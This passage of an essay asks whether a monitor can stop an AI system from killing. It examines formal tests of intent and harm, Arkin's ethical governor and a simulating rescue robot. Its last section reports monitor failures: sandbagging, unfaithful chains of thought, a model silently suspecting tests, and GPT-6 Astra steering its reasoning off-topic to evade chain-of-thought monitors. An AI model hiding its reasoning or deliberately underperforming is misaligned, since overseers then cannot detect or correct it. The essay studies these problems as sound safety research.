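The first version has trouble with actions that have more than one sufficient reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb where two people, Rufus and Sibella, are having lunch. He gains 50 from each death. If we ignore the risk of prison and subtract 5 for the trouble of planting the bomb, the bombing is worth 95 to him. If Rufus's death were guaranteed without the bomb, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it. The same is true of Sibella's death. Because Louis wants both deaths and either is reason enough to plant the bomb, he intends neither under the first version.

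Ward and colleagues' second version allows the test to guarantee several outcomes together. With both deaths guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100, which is more than 95. Louis intends every outcome in a set that would change his choice if guaranteed, as long as no smaller part of the set would be enough to change it. This condition excludes side effects. If the bomb would also kill a waiter, guaranteeing all three deaths would still change Louis's choice, but guaranteeing the other two is enough, so he doesn't intend the waiter's death.

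The third version of the test accounts for chance. In Ward and colleagues' example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal doesn't arrive, the submarine picks a direction at random and may still hit the mines. The spy wanted that outcome but didn't intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever signal the spy sent. The test therefore guarantees outcomes only in particular *settings*, or ways the uncertain facts could turn out, and again uses the smallest sets that work.

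In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π, a rule that selects an action in each situation, and could have followed another policy π′. Let Y be a set of outcome variables and W the settings in which the test fixes them. The main condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed in W),

where EU is expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. "Fixed" means that the variables in Y take the values they would have had under π. If the condition holds and nothing can be removed from Y or W without breaking it, the agent intentionally causes those values in those settings.

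The third version matters more to a court than to a monitor. A court may need to know whether the spy's signal sank this submarine, but a monitor has to decide before the submarine sets off, so it only has to check whether the spy's plan works in some setting that the spy thinks possible.

### Disagreement over which outcome an agent intends

Ward and colleagues built on a similar calculation by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which first identifies the variables that an agent acts to affect, such as whether the patient lives. It then identifies the value the agent intends to bring about, which is the best one the agent thinks its action might lead to. In the poisoning, surgery and factory cases, this calculation gives the same answers as the test based on guarantees.

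The two approaches give different answers when the best result is outside the agent's control. Suppose the inheritance doubles if the man dies in an earthquake, and there is a tiny chance of one tonight. If the variable is how he dies, an earthquake is the best value that might follow the poisoning. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends him to die in an earthquake and does not intend him to die of poison. Ward and colleagues raised this problem with the example of a video app that earns most when its user falls asleep with the app running. Their own definition avoids it, because they proved that under that definition an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision can affect.

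Both approaches depend on how the person building the model divides the world into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. Someone can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it before it comes round to the five. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts it intends the collision but not the death, because the man's body would stop the trolley even if he survived. If the model has a single variable for both, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving.

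This gives whoever chooses the variables a lot of power over what the monitor permits. A plan to use someone's body as a brake would violate a rule against intended deaths in one model and comply with it in the other. The designer could reduce the problem by also forbidding intended collisions, poisonings and so on, but the list would have to cover every physical event that kills people.

### The nephew and his uncle

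A case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why a bad aim and a matching result are not enough to make a killing intentional. A nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew planned to kill his uncle and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over.

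The nephew's beliefs explain why. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe that, given his beliefs, he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so he didn't intend the action at all. Ward and colleagues appeal to his model of the world, in which the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people. A monitor might have better information than the nephew, for example from a camera that recognised the uncle's face. If it used that information in place of his beliefs, it would wrongly conclude that he intended the death, because his action caused it and he gained from it.

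At the time of the accident, the nephew still had an ulterior intent to kill his uncle, since he was committed to doing so when he arrived. A monitor that checked his plan, rather than only his driving, would have had grounds to stop him before he left home. The uncle would then have survived, even though the plan was not the cause of his death. This is probably the best argument for monitoring plans rather than individual actions. It also means that the monitor has to keep track of a plan over time, because the nephew's driving would not reveal his intent.

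### Side effects and ordinary planning

The factory case is a serious problem for the watchdog proposal. One of the main fears about advanced AI is that a system with no hostility towards people will pursue some other goal and destroy something they need along the way. A watchdog that prohibits only direct intent would not halt such a system. Ashton expects side effects to be the more common problem with algorithms in general, because a program that focuses on one outcome and lacks common sense may adopt policies that any human would reject.

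In the companion paper's insurance bomb example, a man can bomb a plane for an insurance payout or spend the day shopping. Ashton gives the payout a value of 100, the shopping a value of 1, and the passengers' deaths some negative value. If that value is −10, the bombing is worth 90. If the payout were guaranteed either way, shopping would be worth 101 and he would choose it, so he intends the payout. If the deaths were guaranteed either way, shopping would be worth −9 and he would still choose the bombing, so he doesn't intend the deaths. Ashton obtained this result with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and with an earlier one by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. A monitor that used either definition to prohibit only intended deaths would allow the bombing.

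The obvious remedy is to add oblique intent, which covers both the bomb and the factory. It is also more practical, because Ashton's definition of oblique intent doesn't use the agent's utilities. The monitor only has to detect that the agent intends something else and considers the deaths almost certain.

Much ordinary planning meets the same description. Suppose a program plans a new main road, and the accident record of similar roads suggests 12 deaths over 20 years. If the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 6 in a million. If the program knows this and recommends the road anyway, it obliquely intends at least one death, and it is more certain that someone will die than many murderers are.

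Small risks also accumulate when a machine repeats an action many times, as Ashton notes. If a delivery vehicle has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on each trip, a death is far from practically certain on any single trip. Over ten million trips, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. The monitor's result would depend on whether it evaluated one trip or the plan for the whole fleet.

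The table compares the results, assuming the monitor uses Ward and colleagues' test for direct intent and Ashton's definition of oblique intent. The last column gives the response most people would probably want.

| Plan | Direct intent to kill? | Oblique intent to kill? | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning for an inheritance | Yes | Not needed | Halt |
| Surgery with a 30% risk of death | No | No | Allow |
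| Factory process that poisons a village | No | Yes | Halt |
| Insurance bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding | No | Yes | Halt |
| Main road with 12 expected deaths | No | Yes | Allow |

The factory and the road have the same entries in both columns on intent, so no rule that uses only these two kinds of intent can stop one and allow the other. Raising the threshold for practical certainty doesn't help, because the road's deaths are about as certain as any forecast can be. A rule that protected only identifiable victims would cover the villagers and not the unknown drivers, but it would also permit a plan to poison one in every hundred houses, chosen at random.

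A more promising rule would compare the plan with its alternatives. The factory has a clean process available, whereas the road may replace a more dangerous one or shorten ambulance journeys. A monitor could then halt a program only over deaths that a reasonable alternative would avoid. However, someone has to decide what is reasonable. A lower speed limit would almost always save some lives but make journeys longer, and the clean factory process costs 40 in lost earnings. Applying such a rule means comparing forecasts of deaths and judging whether the benefits justify them, and neither step depends much on the program's intention.

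Ashton's definition of direct intent has the same problem if a monitor applies its implicit-aim clause literally. The factory program would directly intend the villagers' deaths, contrary to Ward and colleagues' result, because it had an alternative that was less likely to kill them. But the robot that carries a bread knife to the table would also intend a death, because leaving the knife in the drawer was less likely to kill anyone. Ashton says that a control based on this clause would need to be balanced against the agent's main task, since a very safe autonomous car might otherwise never leave the garage.

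Courts handle these cases partly through rules outside the definition of intent. A defence of necessity can excuse someone who causes harm to prevent something worse, and the doctrine of double effect can protect a surgeon who injures a patient to save them. Courts can also reach a lesser verdict, such as recklessness, and impose a lighter sentence than they would for murder. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for judging the culpability of AI systems, suggests that a goal such as maximising user engagement at all costs might point to recklessness or negligence when it foreseeably leads to harm. A monitor that can only halt the main system or let it run has no equivalent of a lesser verdict, and nobody can offer a defence before it acts.

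### What the test requires from the program

To apply Ward and colleagues' test, a monitor needs the value the main system places on each outcome, its beliefs about what its actions will cause, and the alternatives it had. Some conventional planning software stores all of this. The factory program might have a list of processes, a forecast for each and a formula for earnings. A monitor with access to these could set the villagers' deaths to "certain" under the clean process and recalculate.

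With software of this kind, the monitor might not need the numbers. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the causal diagram of its decision contains a path from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. In the factory's diagram, no path leads from the deaths to the earnings, so the monitor can rule out direct intent from the diagram alone. A designer who makes the program's utility depend on deaths creates such a path, but the path doesn't prove intent.

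An observer can't infer the values from the action alone. In a variant of the factory case, the villagers are suing the owner, and their deaths would end a lawsuit worth 45. The poisonous process earns 55 from production, so the total is still 100. The clean process earns 60, or 105 if the deaths are guaranteed, so this program intends to kill the villagers. It opens the same valves as the original program, for the same total and with the same number of deaths, and differs only in how the 100 breaks down.

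The verdict can also depend on which alternatives are considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both the money and the good impression if the alternative is not working, but only the impression if the alternative is another job with the same pay. They let whoever applies the definition choose the comparison, and accept that people may disagree about which one is right. Ashton worries that a program could avoid a finding of intent by arranging to have only one option left when it acts, because his definition requires a choice.

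Some programs learn by *model-free reinforcement learning*. They try actions, receive rewards and gradually estimate how good each action is in each situation. After enough training, such a program might store the number 95 for poisoning and 0 for waiting. It doesn't store where the 95 came from, and it need not contain any prediction that the man will die. The monitor can't treat the death as guaranteed and recalculate, because the program has no calculation to repeat.

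*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses whether such programs might have something like the defence of automatism, on which courts have acquitted people who did harm in their sleep. If they did, perhaps they couldn't act intentionally. That may matter to a court, but it wouldn't protect the man in the example, because a monitor that stopped only intentional killings would have to let the program poison him.

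Large language models fall between these extremes. They can write out a plan with reasons and alternatives, and their internal activations may represent some of the same things, but neither is necessarily a reliable record of why the system acts.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Juries convict people of murder even though people don't have legible utilities either. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to look at his intent. The jurors had to infer it from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. In principle, a jury could infer a machine's intent in the same way.

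Ward and colleagues developed a version of their test that doesn't require calculating utilities. The observer fixes an outcome in the agent's surroundings and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. A program that stops buying poison when it learns that the man has already died was probably buying it to kill him. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts the definition, calls it behavioural rather than mentalistic, meaning that the observer doesn't have to settle whether the program has a mind.

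Ward and colleagues proved that the behavioural test agrees with the original one under two assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy however its surroundings change, and it must switch policies only when doing so benefits it. No real system fully satisfies these assumptions, so in practice the result is evidence and not proof.

They applied the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player normally runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level. Other researchers had taken an agent that had always trained with the coin at the far end and placed the coin in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran on, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them, evidence that it intended to get the coin. With the coin at the end of the level, the two agents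 would have looked much alike.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin, unless the user was allergic. The change suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user medical help.

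Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused to translate the text. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone how to make it. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the extra sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The observer meant to change one fact about the world but may also have changed what GPT-4 believed or valued.

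A different approach compares what an agent did with everything it could have done. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) considers a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The method uses a model of the road to estimate how close the car's policy was to the one most likely to cause the collision. If the safest possible driving would have hit the pedestrian 10% of the time, the most dangerous 90%, and the car's own policy 88%, that would be evidence of intent. If even the safest driving would have hit the pedestrian 87% of the time, the car had little influence over the outcome, and the same 88% would be almost no evidence of intent.

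The comparison works less well for side effects. The program chose the more lethal of the factory's two processes, as a program that intended to kill the villagers would have. Adding a third process that was deadlier but earned only 90 would help distinguish the two programs, because one that aimed only to maximize earnings would not choose it.

Both methods suit an investigation better than a watchdog. An investigator can run many trials in a simulator, but a monitor has to judge one plan before the main system carries it out. The monitor could run a copy of the main system, tell it that the man is already dead and check whether it still orders the poison. That might detect a poisoner, but the monitor would need the resources to run a second system as large as the first, and the copy would have to believe what it was told. In the factory case, if the copy were told that the villagers were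 already dead, it would still choose the poisonous process, just as a program with no intention of killing them would.

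## What counts as killing or harming a person

Each test for intent refers to an outcome, such as the man's death in the poisoning case, without defining it. The designer of a monitor that forbids killing has to specify which events count as killing a person, and "kill", "person" and "cause" are all hard to define in terms a machine can check.

### Where simple definitions fail

A designer might start with the *but-for test*, which courts also use. Under this test, an action kills someone if, but for that action, the person would still be alive.

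Suppose a hospital program controls the ventilator of a patient who is of sound mind and asks her doctors to switch it off. If the program does so, she dies when she would otherwise have lived, so by this test it has killed her. But under English law, a doctor who withdraws treatment at such a patient's request commits no crime, while an heir who sneaks in and switches off the same ventilator commits murder. The ventilator receives the same command in both cases, so to tell them apart, a monitor would need to know who made the decision, what the patient wanted and whether she was fit to decide.

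The test also counts deaths that are only remotely connected to the AI's action. If the household robot orders light bulbs and the delivery van kills a cyclist, the test counts the death because the cyclist would be alive without the order. The designer could count only deaths that follow within a few steps, but that would exclude murders planned over more steps.

But the test also misses some obvious killings. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so the refugees would have died anyway. By the but-for test, the drone killed nobody. Philosophers call this problem *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

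A definition of killing must also settle whether omissions count. If the resident collapses and the robot carries on dusting, most people would say that it let her die, and some that it killed her. A definition limited to actions excludes this case, but one that includes every failure to act makes the robot responsible for anyone it could have saved, including strangers it could have helped with its owner's money. Courts usually ask whether the person had a duty to help, which again depends on facts outside the robot's behaviour. A monitor that can only halt the robot couldn't prevent this kind of death even if it detected the omission, because a halted robot can't call an ambulance.

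Suppose a plan spreads risk over a million people, giving each an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 37%. Adding up the risks makes this plan equivalent to killing one person for certain, but Beckers and colleagues argue that such a sum is not always appropriate. A limit on the risk to each individual would allow the plan, along with any number of similar plans, whose risks would add up like those of the delivery vehicle's repeated trips.

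### Vague edges and exploitable gaps

Some of these difficulties arise because the words are vague. People disagree, for example, about when in pregnancy a new person begins to exist. The law tolerates vague words because a judge can hear both sides of an unusual case and decide what the word should cover. Few cases are borderline, and a debatable verdict in one doesn't weaken the rule against murder. A monitor could similarly stop the main system and ask a person to decide borderline cases, provided the decision can wait.

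A gap is a case that nearly everyone would judge the same way but the rule gets wrong. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, an article by a rescue-robotics specialist, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, so it might run over someone in thick insulated clothing, even though nobody doubts that they are a person. A judge who found a gap like this in a statute could often interpret the statute according to its purpose, whereas a monitor applies the rule it has.

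Gaps in a rule matter more when a planner searches for the best plan the rule allows. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, of which ten are lethal, and the monitor's rule blocks nine of those. If the planner chose at random from the remaining 991, it would pick the lethal one about 0.1% of the time, but it picks the plan with the highest score. If lethal plans tend to score well because they skip precautions that use a lot of resources, the one the rule misses may well have the highest score, even if the planner isn't trying to evade the monitor.

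### Conditions that a planner must not disturb

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worried about programs that carry out an order exactly but do damage in the process. Their examples include a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

They worked with *classical planning*, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. Each action comes with a list of its effects. They added two kinds of condition. A *dont-disturb* condition specifies a statement C, and if C is true of something at the start, it must still be true of that thing after every step of the plan. A *restore* condition requires only that C be true again at the end. A dont-disturb condition overrides the user's order, and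 the order overrides a restore condition, so the program would not destroy a valuable file even if ordered to, but would leave a drawer open if the task required it.

For the disk, C might be "this file either exists on the disk or has a copy on tape". Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each condition. Deleting an uncopied file called *paper* would make C false, so the planner has to try one of four repairs:

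- *Disavow*: ignore the problem, if the bad effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, because the file existed.
- *Confront*: if the bad effect occurs only in certain circumstances, make sure that those circumstances don't arise. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
- *Evade*: make C true in another way. The planner can copy the file to tape first.
- *Refuse*: leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

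The planner therefore either copies the file before deleting it or frees the space by other means. The check is fast because the work for each new action is proportional to the number of its effects times the length of the conditions.

A designer could try the same method with C as "this person is alive". It would stop the overdose only if the description of "give ten times the dose" listed the resident's death among its effects. If the description listed only "the tablets are in the resident's hand", the plan would pass. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the program has complete and correct information, that every effect is predictable and that nothing changes unless the program changes it. The last assumption removes most of the difficulties with causes and omissions, because nobody in such a world would die of a heart attack, or anything else, while the program did nothing.

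They considered extending the conditions to harm that people do to themselves, but expected problems, because a robot with incomplete information might reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could perhaps prevent. They presented the scheme as an illustration of the technical problems and did not claim it was the right way to define harm.

### Harm compared with what?

A dont-disturb condition compares the world with its state when the order arrived. That comparison stops working once people can fall ill or recover by themselves, because a patient who is worse off than yesterday may still be better off than she would have been without treatment. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some *default action*. Their measure is

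harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)).

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is any outcome the default action might have produced, P(y\*) is the probability of that outcome given everything that did happen, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" means only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action count as harm.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80 patients in 100 alive, so a rule that counts deaths can't distinguish them. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, whereas 10 of the 20 patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment,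 the expected harm per patient is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

The expected harm depends on the default. If a passing stranger leaves the patient untreated, the expected harm is 0, because the natural default for a stranger is no treatment. If a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 leaves the patient untreated, the default is treatment 1. Half of untreated patients die, and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The table extends the calculation to all three choices, assuming that whether one treatment works for a patient is independent of whether the other does.

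| Action | Expected harm if the default is no treatment | Expected harm if the default is treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

A monitor with a limit of 0.2 would forbid leaving the patient untreated under one default and permit it under the other. Richens and colleagues let whoever uses the definition choose the default, and they regard this freedom as an advantage because people who talk about harm usually have some comparison in mind. A watchdog's designer must therefore choose a default in advance for every situation the main system might meet, which includes deciding which people that system has a duty to help.

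Beckers and colleagues think a default action is the wrong starting point. If a doctor gives the standard drug and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction, the default action is the one the doctor took, so the harm comes out as zero. Richens and colleagues reply that one can choose "no treatment" as the default in such a case. Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, the level of wellbeing that the person was entitled to expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

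- The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, that alternative would not actually have led to something worse.

In their example, Bob's self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car on a highway, but Bob needs ten seconds to take over. The car swerves into the safety fence and injures him. They score no injury at 1, which is the default, Bob's injury at 0.5, and the worse injury from a collision at 0. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the swerve harmed Bob but not strictly, because he would otherwise have had the worse injury. Bob says he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as a third option, the swerve strictly harmed him. The definition shows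 what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but it doesn't settle their dispute, and its inventors didn't intend it to.

The definition also gives the expected answer for the drone, because its test for causation lets us hold some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not attack, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them, so the bombing caused their deaths.

Richens and colleagues object that the same step produces false accusations. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though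 the soldier would have died either way. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by choosing which causal paths to count in each case. Beckers and colleagues answer that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom to get the verdict they want.

Each side has a point, and the disagreement may not matter much in court, where lawyers can argue about the model afterward. But a monitor needs the model before the event. Applying either definition also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which no sensor can record. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that checking their definition is computationally intractable in general, although they expect the models used in practice to be small enough to make it feasible.

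### An ethical governor for lethal force

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an *ethical governor* that checks the planned actions of armed military robots for harm. It is a separate component between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, a position much like a watchdog monitor's.

The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It then goes through these steps:

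1. It checks that the robot has identified the target with more certainty than a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. One prohibition applies if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It checks a list of obligations. Unless at least one of them requires force, it blocks the attack.
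4. It starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the firing position that would neutralise the target with the least destruction and without breaking a prohibition. If no position is permissible, or even the best one is too destructive for the military value of the target, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

When the governor blocks an attack, the robot continues its mission and the operator receives the reason. Arkin's group implemented the design in a simulator. In a review of the few attempts to build robot ethics, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) classed his work as simulation-based. Arkin told Hyman, a technology journalist, that he didn't know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the design. He told Robohub, a robotics site, that he believed the framework could also apply to service robots and that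 his group had developed a version for health care.

The governor does not have to work out what counts as killing, because the robot's software already labels some actions as lethal and the governor examines only those. It cannot detect that an ordinary action, such as parking across the entrance to a field hospital, will lead to someone's death. Its designers also assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately enough. Given those labels and that assumption, the governor only has to compare a list of facts with a list of rules, which a small program can do.

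### A robot that simulates the consequences

The robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) instead predicts the result of each possible action and chooses between them. In the paper's illustration, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground, and the robot scores the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If it stands still or goes left, it is safe (0) but the person falls in (10). If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. If it goes right, it bumps into the person at low speed before she reaches the hole, and both score 4.

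If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it moves to the right. A watchdog that halted the robot whenever it was about to hit someone would have let her fall.

The researchers used small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole. The robots that stood in for people couldn't detect the hole and drove ahead, avoiding obstacles. Twice a second, the ethical robot's software simulated about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds into the future. A tracking system supplied each robot's position.

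When the ethical robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When one other robot was heading for the hole, the ethical robot always intercepted it. In 33 further runs, the researchers sent two robots towards the hole at once from the same distance. The ethical robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of the runs, including both in 9%, and saved neither in about 42%. In some runs, its simulations gave it no reason to prefer either robot, so it tried to reach both and arrived too late. Its successes were largely due to chance, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes meant that it detected danger to one robot first and went to save that one.

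A rule for breaking ties would probably help in this arena, since the failure came from the choice between actions, not from the definition of harm. Harm was easy to define because the only danger was the hole. The designers programmed its location into the simulation, the other robots moved predictably, and ten seconds was long enough to include every consequence that mattered. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* points out that a simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. But a simulation can only score outcomes that its designer thought to include, and a house contains many more dangers than this arena did.

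### Rough rules that err towards stopping

Supporters of the watchdog can reply that it doesn't need an exact definition of killing, because a rough rule is enough if it stops the main system in every doubtful case. Many factory presses have a curtain of light beams in front of them, and the press stops when anything breaks a beam, whether it's a hand or a broom handle. The curtain doesn't need to distinguish between them, because all the danger is in one place and a stopped press harms nobody.

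Away from the press, unnecessary stops can do harm. Suppose a household robot makes 500 plans a day, one plan in ten million would kill someone, and a monitor catches every lethal plan but also stops 1% of harmless ones. With a million such robots, the monitors would stop about 50 lethal plans and about five million harmless ones a day. If more than one in 100,000 of those unnecessary stops led to a death, for example because a resident missed her heart medicine, the monitors would cause more deaths than they prevented. Owners would also be tempted to switch the monitors off, since each robot would stop unnecessarily about five times a day.

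A cautious rule can also hold the main system responsible for dangers that it didn't create. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that manages Alice's investment. She has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant could make a trade that adds a certain $10, or it could cancel the investment and return her $80. Suppose it scores each option by the average amount she gets back minus 0.004 times the variance. The variance is 10,000 with or without the trade, so making the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, while cancelling scores 80. The assistant therefore cancels, giving up the certain $10 and a profitable investment, because it treats the market's risk as if it had caused it.

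The same thing could happen in the resident's house. Suppose she has a 2-in-1,000 chance of dying this week with the robot's help and 5 in 1,000 without it. A monitor that halts the robot whenever the risk of death exceeds 1 in 1,000 would more than double her risk. The monitor could avoid this mistake by comparing the two figures, but it would need a forecast of what would happen without the robot, and the rule would no longer be rough.

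Caution can sacrifice little benefit when that forecast is good. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The calculation used one drug, one symptom scale and a known default of no dose.

Making a rule stricter doesn't protect against dangers that the rule doesn't measure. Widening the half-metre limit on blades to two metres would stop the robot from slicing bread whenever the resident came into the kitchen, but it wouldn't prevent the overdose.

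## Reading a plan from a system's words and internal states

Even with a perfect definition of killing, a monitor would need evidence that the main system is planning to kill. If a language model does the household robot's planning, the monitor could examine the robot's past actions, the chain of thought the model writes before it acts, or the model's internal activations.

### Actions so far

An action monitor reads a log of the model's commands and their results. Suppose a robot controlled by the model orders rat poison on Monday, cancels the nurse's visit on Tuesday and unplugs the telephone on Wednesday. Each step has an ordinary explanation, but few would explain all three. To flag the log as suspicious, the monitor must analyze the steps together and account for the fact that a nurse might notice the symptoms of poisoning.

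Actions are good evidence because the main system can't carry out a plan without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released that September, concludes that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough without any record of the model's reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to recognise because it can look like an honest mistake. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test may give the same answers as one that doesn't know the material.

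If a robot is handing over ten times the proper dose of a medicine, the monitor should stop it whether or not the robot intends the overdose. It is difficult to detect the overdose early, because until the robot counts out the tablets, its log may contain only an ordinary trip to the medicine cabinet.

### The chain of thought

A system's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the system acts on it. The monitor is usually a second language model that receives a description of the prohibited behaviour and a transcript of the main system's work, then returns a score or a verdict. If a robot's model writes that giving a woman the wrong tablets would let her nephew inherit sooner, the monitor can recognise the plan before the robot opens the medicine cabinet.

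A model has some reason to write its plans down. It can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so it may need to record intermediate results, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. But it may not write down everything that influences it, and what it writes may not be the real basis for its actions.

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought have had encouraging results in some tests. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published tests in which a model had to complete an ordinary office task and a secret harmful one, which took about 25 steps on average. A second model monitored the work without knowing about the secret task. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a monitor reading only the chain of thought flagged 96% of a set of conversations from these tests, even though the company had selected them for stealthiness. However, the tests give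 the model its secret goal in words, which probably makes the model more likely to write about that goal.

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning text is complete by changing one thing in the input. If the change affects the answer, it should appear in the reasoning. In one group of health questions, OpenAI found that such a change shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. A monitor reading only that text would have had difficulty detecting the change's influence.

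Models can also suspect things about their situation without writing them down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools for interpreting internal states on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. Those tools can be wrong too, but the result suggests that a clean chain of thought is weak evidence that a model has no hidden considerations.

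### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's *monitorability* was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI tested it both under ordinary conditions and after telling the model to evade detection.

Under ordinary conditions, OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. For most lengths of reasoning, the monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, and some were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote longer ones, most of the difference disappeared, but some remained on the health questions and in a test of destructive actions.

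Monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because of a test in which both models leaked the same confidential figures but Astra hid them less skilfully. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide them. Monitors given everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well each model could control the style and content of its reasoning. It paired exam questions with instructions such as to write the chain of thought only in lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, a user asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

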